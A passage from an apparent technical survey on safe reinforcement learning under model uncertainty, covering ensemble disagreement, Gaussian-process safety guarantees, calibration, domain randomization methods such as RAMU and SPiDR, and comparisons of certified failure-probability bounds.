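The first part measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the members' disagreement, measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict that a car's speed after braking will be 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The aleatoric variance is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the five predictions, is 0.02.

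### Where the resemblance to a posterior ends

Networks trained on the same data from different initial weights tend to disagree where the data leave several explanations open, which is also where a posterior is wide. For simple models with plenty of data, estimates fitted to resampled data vary about as much as samples from the posterior. Each network in the ensemble is also a complete transition kernel, so a planner can compute a policy's cost under each one, as it would with posterior samples.

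An ensemble has no explicit prior. In a region without data, its predictions depend on the architecture and the random starting weights, neither of which was chosen to express a belief about the system. Resampling the data, as in bagging, adds no information about that region.

The members also share errors. Suppose each member's prediction error combines a common part with standard deviation 2 and an individual part with standard deviation 1. The members then disagree by only about 1, the size of the individual part, while the average prediction of five members has an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{4+1/5}$, or 2.05. Adding members reduces only the 1/5 term. The common part can come from an architecture that cannot represent the true dynamics, which is why Frauenknecht and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of model error only if the networks have sufficient capacity.

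Policy optimization makes errors shared by the ensemble's members more harmful. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If all members underestimate the cost of a manoeuvre, the constraint allows it and the optimizer may use it. An ensemble that is accurate on the recorded data can therefore be wrong about the states the new policy visits.

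### Why five members cannot locate a 5% tail

In the best case, the five members are independent draws from the posterior. The highest of their five costs then has a $0.95^5$, or 77%, chance of falling below the posterior's 95th percentile. On average, one sixth of the posterior has a higher cost than all five. If a policy chosen before the draws stays within budget under all five, we can be 95% confident only that it exceeds the budget in less than 45% of the posterior. Lowering that 45% bound to 5% takes 59 draws.

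Even if the costs are assumed to follow a normal distribution, an estimate of the 95th percentile from five draws is unreliable. The percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the planner has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from those draws. To be 95% confident of reaching the true percentile, it has to go 4.2 sample standard deviations above the sample mean.

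With only five draws, a policy that exceeds the budget in half of the posterior still passes the check about 3% of the time. Using the same draws to choose the policy weakens the check further, as in the scenario approach.

### From the highest sampled cost to a guarantee

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* introduced LAMBDA, a method for robots that see only camera images. LAMBDA fits a normal distribution to the weights that a single training run passes through and samples models from it, which takes less memory than training an ensemble. It simulates a policy in several sampled models, five in the paper's illustration. It then constrains the highest estimated cost and, to encourage exploration, maximizes the highest estimated return.

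After training, LAMBDA was the only method tested that met the cost budget in all six simulated navigation tasks, although in one it never learned to push a box to its goal. It also found safer and more rewarding policies than a version that averaged over five models. During training, however, it incurred about as much cost as older methods, and the paper leaves safety during learning as an open problem.

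As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, address that problem with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its posterior has exact formulas for a mean $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ at each state-action pair $z$ after $n$ episodes. The plausible models are all functions $f$ that satisfy

$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

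for every $z$ and every state coordinate $j$. ActSafe's pessimistic cost is a policy's highest expected cost over these models.

The learner starts from policies known to be safe and runs those whose trajectories have the most uncertain dynamics. As the plausible set shrinks, it adds nearby policies whose cost it can now bound. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward.

The resulting guarantee is that the band covers a fixed true function. It assumes a known limit $B$ on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness. The band is wide because it has to contain the function everywhere and in every episode. With $B=1$, one coordinate and $\delta=0.05$, the formula that Vignola and colleagues use for $\beta_n$ gives at least 3.8 standard deviations, and more as data accumulate.

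Maximizing cost over infinitely many functions is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods approximate the maximum with heuristics, which gives up the guarantee. Their own method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, replaces the maximum with a finite list:

1. Before learning starts, draw $M$ functions from the Gaussian process prior.
2. At each episode, clip every function so that it stays inside the current band.
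3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted return whose expected cost is at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under all $M$ functions.

The third step also requires the policy's predicted trajectory to pass through enough uncertain states. When no safe policy meets this requirement, exploration ends, and the learner keeps the best safe policy.

Suppose at least one of the $M$ functions lies within $\zeta$ of the true one everywhere. Clipping cannot move it further away, because the true function is inside the band. A policy's expected costs under the two functions then differ by at most

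$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. Lowering the budget by $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the difference. The policy therefore stays within the true budget in every episode with probability at least $1-2\delta$, which allows $\delta$ for having no close sample and $\delta$ for a band that misses the truth. Unlike in the scenario approach, the true system need not be a draw from the sampled distribution.

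### How many samples the guarantee needs

Let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a function drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. Asking it to stay near the true function instead multiplies this probability by at least $e^{-B^2/2}$. The method draws each coordinate independently, so all $d_x$ coordinates are close with probability at least $p=e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$. All $M$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, and requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

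$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

With $B=1$, $\phi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives an overall guarantee of 90%, the number of samples grows as follows.

| State coordinates | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | 3,284 |
| 4 | 3.6 million |
| 7 | 131 billion |

A value of 3 for $\phi$ is generous. Over 100 steps with $C_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, keeping $\Delta_\zeta$ down to 1 requires $\zeta=0.00001$ for a single coordinate, and a random function is almost never that close to the true function everywhere.

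Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments. Under the assumptions of the table, the probability that 30 samples include a close match is 60% for one coordinate and 0.002% for four. Their neural-network version uses an ensemble of five, and they state that the theorems don't apply to it because nothing ensures that any member is close to the truth.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. A constraint needs only one sampled model at least as costly as the real system, even if the two differ in other ways. If the real system were drawn from the same distribution as the samples, its cost under a fixed policy would exceed every sampled cost with probability 1/31 (about 3%) for 30 samples and 1/6 for five. A small number of samples can therefore work well on average over a prior, but a guarantee for every permitted system takes millions of samples.

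### Results with 30 samples and with five

On two simulated tasks, pendulum swing-up and cart-pole swing-up, the method with 30 samples stayed within budget throughout training and reached nearly optimal returns. Applying the budget only to the mean model led to violations on both tasks.

These main experiments drew a new transition error at every step. The theory does not cover this, and it lets errors cancel along a run. In a separate comparison, functions drawn once from the prior also produced no violations, while functions redrawn from the posterior at each episode produced small violations on the cart. In all these experiments, the planner subtracted a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget instead of enforcing the budget exactly.

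Vignola and colleagues tested the five-member ensemble on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task, each starting from a model and policy trained on recorded data. The learner stayed within budget in every episode, while a similar learner without a safety margin exceeded it in some tasks. On the cart task, larger ensembles kept costs further below the budget and slightly reduced performance.

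Another test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions. The learner then trained for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. Its budget limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact. The learner improved on the first policy and stayed within budget, while a version that used the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs.

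The car's underlying state has seven coordinates, so 131 billion samples would be needed under the table's assumptions. The result with five ensemble members shows that guarding against their disagreement helps in practice. We can't tell from it how often five members would miss a dangerous error, especially since the initial data came from the same car on the same task.

### Checking predicted errors against real ones

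A more direct test compares the disagreement with the model's actual errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) does this for a published model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model's developers subtract the disagreement among its five members from the reward to steer policies away from unreliable predictions. Singh compared the model's predictions with ten recorded 20-second episodes, divided into 20 trajectories, and also rebuilt the model to test it on episodes absent from its training data.

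The ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But the disagreement was far too small to be a calibrated standard deviation, which would be larger than 68% of the errors if they were normal.

| Model and prediction method | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Published model, one step | 16% |
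| Published model, 100 steps | 4.6% |
| Published model, 100 steps, each member continuing from its own predictions | 33% |
| Rebuilt model, same method, unseen episodes | 42% |
| Three fully separate networks, same method, unseen episodes | 48% |

Part of the problem is that the five ensemble members share one large network, which holds 89% of each member's parameters, and differ only in their small output layers. Any error in the shared network affects all five.

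The published code also feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step. This has the same flaw as planning with an average kernel, because it keeps any one member's persistent error from building up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions closed about three quarters of the gap between disagreement and error at 100 steps, on a logarithmic scale.

Singh traced a third fault to the training objective. The code samples from each member's predicted distribution and penalizes the sample's squared distance from the observed value $y$. The expected penalty, $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, is always lowest at $\sigma=0$, so training pushes the members' estimates of aleatoric noise toward zero no matter how noisy the robot is.

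The study covers one robot, one gait and one data set, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect on safety is unknown. A penalty can still work even if disagreement between ensemble members only ranks errors correctly, because a designer can adjust the penalty's weight. But a cost budget depends on the size of the errors, so if the members differ too little, their highest predicted cost is too low.

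### What recalibration restores

Recalibration uses held-out data to correct the size of the predicted errors. If real outcomes fall below a model's predicted 99th percentile only 95% of the time, the designer can treat that prediction as the 95th percentile. According to Singh, Malik and colleagues brought this idea to learned dynamics in 2019, building on a regression method that Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018.

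No single correction factor worked for the robot model, because restoring 68% coverage required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Singh therefore used nine episodes to fit a separate factor for each prediction length, and tested the factors on the tenth. About 68% of errors then fell within one standard deviation at every length, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. The corrected model therefore still underestimated how often large errors occur, and these errors matter most for a safety limit.

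Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming a normal distribution. The designer divides each calibration episode's error by its predicted standard deviation and sorts the scores. If the new episode is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration episodes, its score exceeds all of theirs with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. Nine episodes can therefore guarantee at most 90% coverage. Each episode has to count as one observation because errors at successive steps depend on each other.

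Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. Suppose familiar states make up 95% of the calibration data, and the corrected intervals cover 98% of errors in those states but only 38% in unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is 95%. If a new policy spends half its time in unfamiliar states, coverage falls to 68%. To restore the guarantee, the designer would need episodes from the new policy, which means running it before knowing whether it is safe.

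Singh found mixed results even without a change of policy. In the rebuilt models, the corrections gave 67% coverage at 100 steps when he pooled the unseen episodes. But when he checked each correction separately on each held-out unit and prediction length, only 72 of 180 cases were calibrated.

### Disagreement as a boundary

A learner can also use disagreement to decide which regions to avoid. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that replaces risky actions with the nearest acceptable ones. During simulated training, entering a region of high uncertainty counts as a failure, just as falling over does. The permitted region grows as the learner collects data.

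This approach reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods on a cart-and-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker. The cart learner failed at most once per run. The approach needs disagreement among the networks only to separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, not to measure the exact size of an error. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the permitted region.

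For models that learn from images, disagreement can fail at this task too. Such models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how it changes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type on four simulated control tasks, with five-member ensembles and predictions of 50 steps. They also tested a model that works directly with joint positions and speeds. When that model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement grew. The latent model's predictions instead drifted back toward familiar states, where the members agreed even though the real system would have been somewhere else.

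The model overestimated the return when the familiar states were also rewarding. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is qualitative, based mainly on two-dimensional plots of the predicted paths. They did not test cost limits, but the same drift could leave an accident out of the predicted path, since a trained robot's familiar states are mostly safe. LAMBDA uses this type of latent model, and taking the highest cost among its samples would not help if all of them drifted back to safe states.

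## Does training in randomized simulators keep constraints satisfied?

An ensemble needs recorded transitions to learn from. A designer with few or none can train in a simulator instead, but has to set its friction, masses and motor strengths without knowing the exact values. Domain randomization draws the simulator's parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $\mu$ at the start of each training episode, and trains a single policy to work across these draws. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists this method among the most common approaches to the mismatch between simulation and reality.

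*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes $\mu$ as a prior for the real system's parameters. Unlike a Bayesian learner, standard domain randomization never updates this prior on real data, so the width of $\mu$ reflects only what the designer considers plausible.

### A limit on the average simulator

With a cost limit, the usual form of domain randomization solves

$$\max_\pi\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r(\pi,P_\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c(\pi,P_\xi)\big]\le d,$$

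where $P_\xi$ is the simulator's kernel with parameters $\xi$. Suppose two simulators are equally likely, and a policy has an expected cost of 0.02 in one and 0.30 in the other. The average is 0.16, so the policy passes a budget of 0.20. If the real system behaves like the costlier simulator, the policy exceeds its budget by half.

Because costs cannot be negative, a policy whose average cost is within the budget can exceed twice the budget on at most half of the simulator distribution, and ten times the budget on at most a tenth. This protection is very weak, and it doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

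A limit on the CVaR across simulators protects against bounded reweightings of $\mu$, by the dual form given earlier. The example policy stays within budget as long as the costlier simulator has a probability of at most 64%. It therefore meets the CVaR limit at $\alpha=0.8$, which allows that probability to reach 62.5%, but not at $\alpha=0.5$, which allows it to reach 100%. A limit on the maximum cost protects against every simulator in the range, and the policy doesn't meet that limit either. But if the real system lies outside the range, even a policy that meets the budget in both simulators could have a cost of 0.40.

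### What theory says about the gap

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much return a policy loses when it moves from randomized simulators to reality, assuming that the real system is one of the simulators. A policy's shortfall in a simulator is how far its return falls below the best possible there.

Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real system, and some policy has a shortfall of at most $C$ in each. Domain randomization chooses the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most $C$, and its total shortfall over all simulators is at most $MC$. No shortfall is negative, so the policy's shortfall in the real system is at most $MC$.

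It remains to find a policy with a small $C$, and this is where memory matters. Like the robot that switched corridors after a collision, a policy with memory can work out which simulator it is in, even though $\mu$ itself stays fixed. For episodes of $H$ steps, Chen and colleagues bound the shortfall by order

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits the expected travel time between any two states. The loss per step shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt H$, and they prove that no policy can do better than this rate in general. The bound needs long episodes, though. Ignoring constants, with $M=10$ and $D=10$ it falls below the largest possible shortfall only after about 1.7 million steps.

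The assumption about travel times rules out permanent damage, and the theorem has no cost limit. Applying the same argument to cost shows only that the real cost is at most $Md$. If a policy identifies its environment by colliding, the collision adds to its cost.

Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so a random draw never matches them exactly. For this case, Chen and colleagues' bound divides by the probability that a draw lands close to the real system. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that this probability is rarely large enough. If ten independent parameters must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, the probability is one in ten billion.

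Hu and colleagues instead choose the policy that minimizes the worst shortfall over all simulators. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, this policy's shortfall is of order $\sqrt{\delta H}$, up to logarithms, where $\delta$ measures the complexity of the simulator class. The guarantee no longer depends on lucky draws, but it still requires the real system to be in the class, and the method still has no separate cost limit.

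### RAMU: a risk measure at every step

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over models with a more cautious summary. Their method, RAMU, puts a distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ on the transition probabilities for each state and action. The expected later cost $Q$ then satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{P\sim\mu_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

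Here $\rho$ is a coherent risk measure, a class that includes the mean and CVaR. RAMU treats reward in the same way, but guards against low reward rather than high cost.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an adversary reweights the models separately at every state and action. The worst reweighting for reward can differ from the worst one for cost. The learner doesn't have to search for either, because sorting a few sampled values and giving more weight to the bad ones has the same effect. However, because the adversary's choices are separate (the uncertainty set is "rectangular"), they can combine errors that never occur together in a real system.

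RAMU needs only one training environment. It creates other models by stretching or shrinking each observed transition:

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

with a separate random $x$ for each coordinate. In the experiments $x$ was between −0.2 and 0.2, so a recorded move of 10 cm became a move of 8 to 12 cm. This covers many small errors without any knowledge of their cause. But a coordinate that did not change in the recorded transition stays unchanged, so a robot that drove straight ahead will not slip sideways in any of the sampled models.

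For each transition, RAMU drew five such models. It weighted them with a risk measure called the Wang transform, which gave 46% of the weight to the model with the highest cost and 6% to the one with the lowest. For normally distributed costs, the transform adds 0.75 standard deviations to the mean, about as much as averaging only the worst 53% of models would.

Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated control tasks with a budget of 100 and tested them in environments with altered physical parameters. The table reports reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

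| Method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization over the parameter that changed in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

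Most of RAMU's improvement came simply from perturbing the transitions, and caution added another six percentage points. Domain randomization helped a great deal when it varied the right parameter, but hardly at all otherwise. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) guards against the worst transition model instead of the worst distribution over models. Its method stayed within budget in 87% of test environments and earned slightly less reward than RAMU.

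### SPiDR: disagreement as a cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the average over simulators but charges the policy for entering situations where they disagree. As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost:

$$J_c(\pi,P^\star)\le\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[J_c(\pi,P_\xi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim x_\xi}\big[W_1(P_\xi,P^\star)(s,a)\big]\Big],$$

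where $x_\xi$ gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state and action in simulator $\xi$, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the later cost in the real system. The proof uses the same duality theorem as the earlier bound for a radius that is too small.

The extra term is an average over visits, so a learner can account for it by adding $\gamma L\,W_1(P_\xi,P^\star)$ to the cost of each step. The increase used by As and colleagues is safe but larger than necessary, because it takes the largest distance over all simulators and multiplies by a further $1/(1-\gamma)$.

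Nobody can compute this increase without data from the real system, because both $L$ and the distance depend on $P^\star$. SPiDR substitutes the variance of the next state across $n$ simulators:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The algorithm then works as follows:

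1. Draw a set of simulators in which to run the policy, and $n$ further simulators for each of them.
2. At every step, let the policy choose an action and simulate its result.
3. Simulate the same action from the same state in the $n$ further simulators, and compute $v$ from the next states.
4. Record $\tilde c$ in place of the ordinary cost.
5. Pass the recorded runs to any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

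### When the safety theorem holds

The main theorem is that a policy within budget under the penalized cost is also within budget in the real system, even if that system is not one of the simulators. This holds if the later cost has a finite slope, the penalty is large enough to cover the true mismatch, and some policy satisfies the stricter limit.

The difficult condition is the size of the penalty. To connect the variance to the true mismatch, As and colleagues assume that

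- the real kernel and every simulator are within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\varepsilon$ of the average simulator at every state and action,
- the state space is bounded, and
- the sampled next states always differ from their mean by at least some amount $c_3$ on average.

With high probability, the largest Wasserstein distance between a simulator and reality is then at most

$$C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n.$$

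The proof compares a simulated next state with a real one by measuring how far each lies from the ensemble's mean. Since $v$ is never below $c_3^2$, a large enough $\lambda$ covers all four terms. Simulated data cannot show how large $\lambda$ must be, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the real system.

The theorem also fits the experiments poorly. If the simulators are deterministic and their parameters vary continuously, each assigns probability one to a next state that has probability zero under the average simulator, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Even with two possible states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the term $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ is about 2.5 times the largest distance between states, so the bound rules nothing out. The theorem gives a reason to penalize disagreement, but only tests can provide evidence that a particular weight is safe.

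### An example where all simulators agree

As and colleagues construct a small problem to show how randomization can underestimate cost. A learner acts once, then stays forever in either a harmless state or a costly one, which pays a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the careful action with probability 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. (The paper leaves the size of the error open, and these figures set it to 0.1.)

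With $\gamma=0.9$, the bold action costs 5.4 in simulation and 6.3 in reality, while the careful action costs 4.5 and 5.4. With a budget of 5.4, a policy trained with domain randomization takes the bold action and exceeds the budget in reality. Using the CVaR or maximum across simulators would not help, because the simulators are identical.

SPiDR's penalty is positive here only because the outcomes are random. The variance is 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one, so the penalty is slightly higher for the careful action, even though it is the safe one. With $\lambda=1$, the learner still takes the bold action 73% of the time, and its real cost is 6.06. With $\lambda=3.6$, it always takes the careful action, and with any larger $\lambda$ no policy is within budget. A budget of 5.6 would allow $\lambda$ from about 3.63 to 4.4.

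### Results in simulation and on robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks where the test dynamics differed from those in training. SPiDR stayed within the constraint limit on all six, while plain domain randomization and training in a single simulator exceeded it on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four locomotion and balancing tasks. On a car-racing task, where the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

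SPiDR and plain domain randomization were also compared on two robots, using policies trained entirely in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with five trials per policy. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow movement commands while keeping its joints away from their limits, with ten trials per policy. Plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both.

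The penalty did not noticeably reduce performance on the real robots. On the car, SPiDR collected more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials. However, RAMU had trained in one simulator without randomization, and As and colleagues did not test RAMU with randomization.

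Training with a lower budget, a simpler precaution, reduced the car's real cost, but not enough to satisfy the constraint, even when the budget was zero. The training algorithm could not find a policy that met a zero budget in simulation. A lower budget also applies the same margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds a larger margin where the simulators disagree.

### Choosing the width and the weight

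A randomization range that is too narrow can leave out the real system, but widening it does not always help. In the simulated car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and domain randomization still exceeded the budget. Varying the throttle does not add the tyre forces missing from the training simulator.

Widening the range can even make a limit on average cost easier to meet. If the designer adds a third equally likely simulator with a cost of 0.02 to the example at the start, the average falls from 0.16 to 0.11, although the costliest simulator is unchanged. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), very broad ranges can also include scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training more erratic and lowers performance. In SPiDR, a wider range also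 raises the penalty. If the next state depends linearly on a parameter, doubling that parameter's range quadruples the variance.

Real data can help set the distribution of simulator parameters. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study methods that fit a normal distribution over these parameters to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, with no remaining spread, if the simulator can represent the real system and the data can identify its parameters.

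With little data, the fitted variance is a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose each observation is an unknown parameter plus noise of known variance. The fitted variance is the amount by which the observed variance exceeds the noise variance, or zero if it doesn't. With ten observations, it is zero on 65% of data sets, so the method would train on a single simulator even though the parameter is still uncertain and a posterior over it would remain wide.

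The penalty weight $\lambda$ involves a similar trade-off. If it is too small, SPiDR behaves like plain domain randomization. If it is too large, the policy avoids useful situations that are safe, or no policy meets the limit. As and colleagues recommend estimating the typical size of $v$ in simulation and choosing weights that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The designer then tests the largest weight on the real system and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

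The first deployment is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, which the designer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator. Each later reduction in the weight shrinks the safety margin, and a few trials give only a rough estimate of expected cost.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed uncertainty set, not to a particular policy in a particular real system. They tested SPiDR on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators, using 20 random seeds for each. SPiDR stayed safe on all three, but they had tuned its penalty separately for each benchmark.

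The Dejavu method tests each new policy before deploying it. It records runs of a policy already known to be safe and reweights their costs by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the same actions. It deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit. In the experiments, the permitted probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was 10%.

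Dejavu earned more reward than SPiDR and also stayed safe. A poor simulator makes Dejavu's test slower to pass but doesn't invalidate the result. But Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from and a large amount of data from the target system, up to 10 million steps on two of the benchmarks, while SPiDR used no data from that system.

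## How much performance does each method give up for its coverage?

Researchers have tested most of these methods on different problems, so the results are hard to compare. The methods can be compared directly on the example of the action that has not failed in 20 trials, because each can turn the same data into an upper bound on the failure probability $p$.

### Six bounds from the same 20 trials

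The methods have a target confidence level of 95%, except for the posterior mean, which has no confidence level. The last column gives the share of the time that a learner with a zero-cost fallback may use the action when the budget is 0.10.

| Method | Calculation | Certified $p$ | Budgets that allow the action | Use at budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | $1/22$ | 0.045 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 100% |
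| Posterior 95th percentile | $1-0.05^{1/21}$ | 0.133 | 0.15, 0.20 | 75% |
| Exact binomial bound | $1-0.05^{1/20}$ | 0.139 | 0.15, 0.20 | 72% |
| Posterior CVaR, worst 5% | $1-\tfrac{21}{22}\,0.05^{1/21}$ | 0.172 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Hoeffding bound | $\sqrt{\ln 20/40}$ | 0.274 | none | 37% |
| 95th percentile, Beta(1,99) prior | $1-0.05^{1/119}$ | 0.025 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 100% |

Coverage depends on what each method would have certified on other data sets, so the next table shows the results of the same six rules for every possible number of failures in 20 trials.

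| Method | Coverage at $p=0.05$ | At $p=0.135$ | At $p=0.21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 64% | 77% | 63% |
| Posterior 95th percentile | 100% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Exact binomial bound | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Posterior CVaR, worst 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95th percentile, Beta(1,99) prior | 26% | 0.01% | 0% |

When a learner mixes with the fallback and $p$ is above the budget, its true cost stays within budget exactly when the certified value is at least $p$. Coverage is then the fraction of data sets on which the learner stays within budget. At $p=0.135$ and a budget of 0.10, the learner that plans with the posterior mean exceeds its budget on 23% of data sets.

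With a uniform prior, the percentile and the exact bound give up almost the same amount of performance and provide almost the same coverage. CVaR and Hoeffding's inequality give up more performance because they are as conservative as the exact bound at a higher confidence level than the designer requested. After 20 trials without a failure, CVaR gives 0.172 and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.274, which match the exact bound at 97.7% and 99.8% confidence.

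The Hoeffding bound is so high because it adds the same margin regardless of how many trials fail, and that margin must be wide enough for a failure rate near one half, where outcomes vary most. With ten failures in 20 trials, the Hoeffding bound is 0.77, not far above the exact bound of 0.70. When failures are rare, more data lower both bounds, but the exact bound falls faster. The Hoeffding bound is about twice the exact bound after 20 trials without failure and nearly six times the exact bound after 200 (0.087 compared with 0.015).

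The Beta(1,99) prior gives up no performance in the first table, but the second table shows why that isn't a reason to use it. Being more cautious about the posterior hardly helps, because even the CVaR is only 0.033 with this prior, so the action still passes under all three budgets.

### A benchmark with many states

Lobo and colleagues compared their value-at-risk recursion, which takes a posterior quantile at every state, with several kinds of ambiguity set. Their largest problem models a pest population with 50 states and five control measures, and a smaller version of it uses fewer posterior samples. In the inventory problem, the learner decides how much stock to buy. The table gives the 5th percentile of each policy's return, so higher is better.

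| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, fewer samples | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk recursion | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| $L_1$ credible regions | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Reshaped $L_1$ credible regions | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust optimization | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

On the full population problem, the loss is 31% larger with credible regions than with the recursion, and twice as large with Hoeffding sets. The loss with credible regions is uncertain, with a margin of error of 1,178. On the inventory problem, the policy computed with Hoeffding sets earns nothing, probably because ordering any stock is unprofitable under the worst kernel. Reshaping the credible regions recovers nearly all of their loss on the inventory problem, but less than half on the full population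 problem.

Soft-robust optimization, which Lobo and colleagues describe as maximizing the mean return over models, is slightly ahead on the inventory problem even though it has no probabilistic guarantee. Its advantage grows as the required confidence falls. At $\delta=0.3$ it has the best percentile return on all four problems, with 165 on RiverSwim compared with 100 for the recursion. The recursion maximizes a lower bound on the percentile return, and when that bound is loose, the resulting policy can have a worse percentile return than one chosen without the bound.

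These results measure conservatism when the prior is right. Lobo and colleagues drew kernels from a posterior, trained on some of them and scored the policies on others. The test kernels therefore came from the distribution that the Bayesian methods assume, so the results don't show how much a wrong prior would lower the scores. The smaller population problem has only 100 test kernels, so about five determine its 5th percentile. None of the problems has a cost limit, and the scores measure the performance the policies achieved rather than any level the methods certified in advance.

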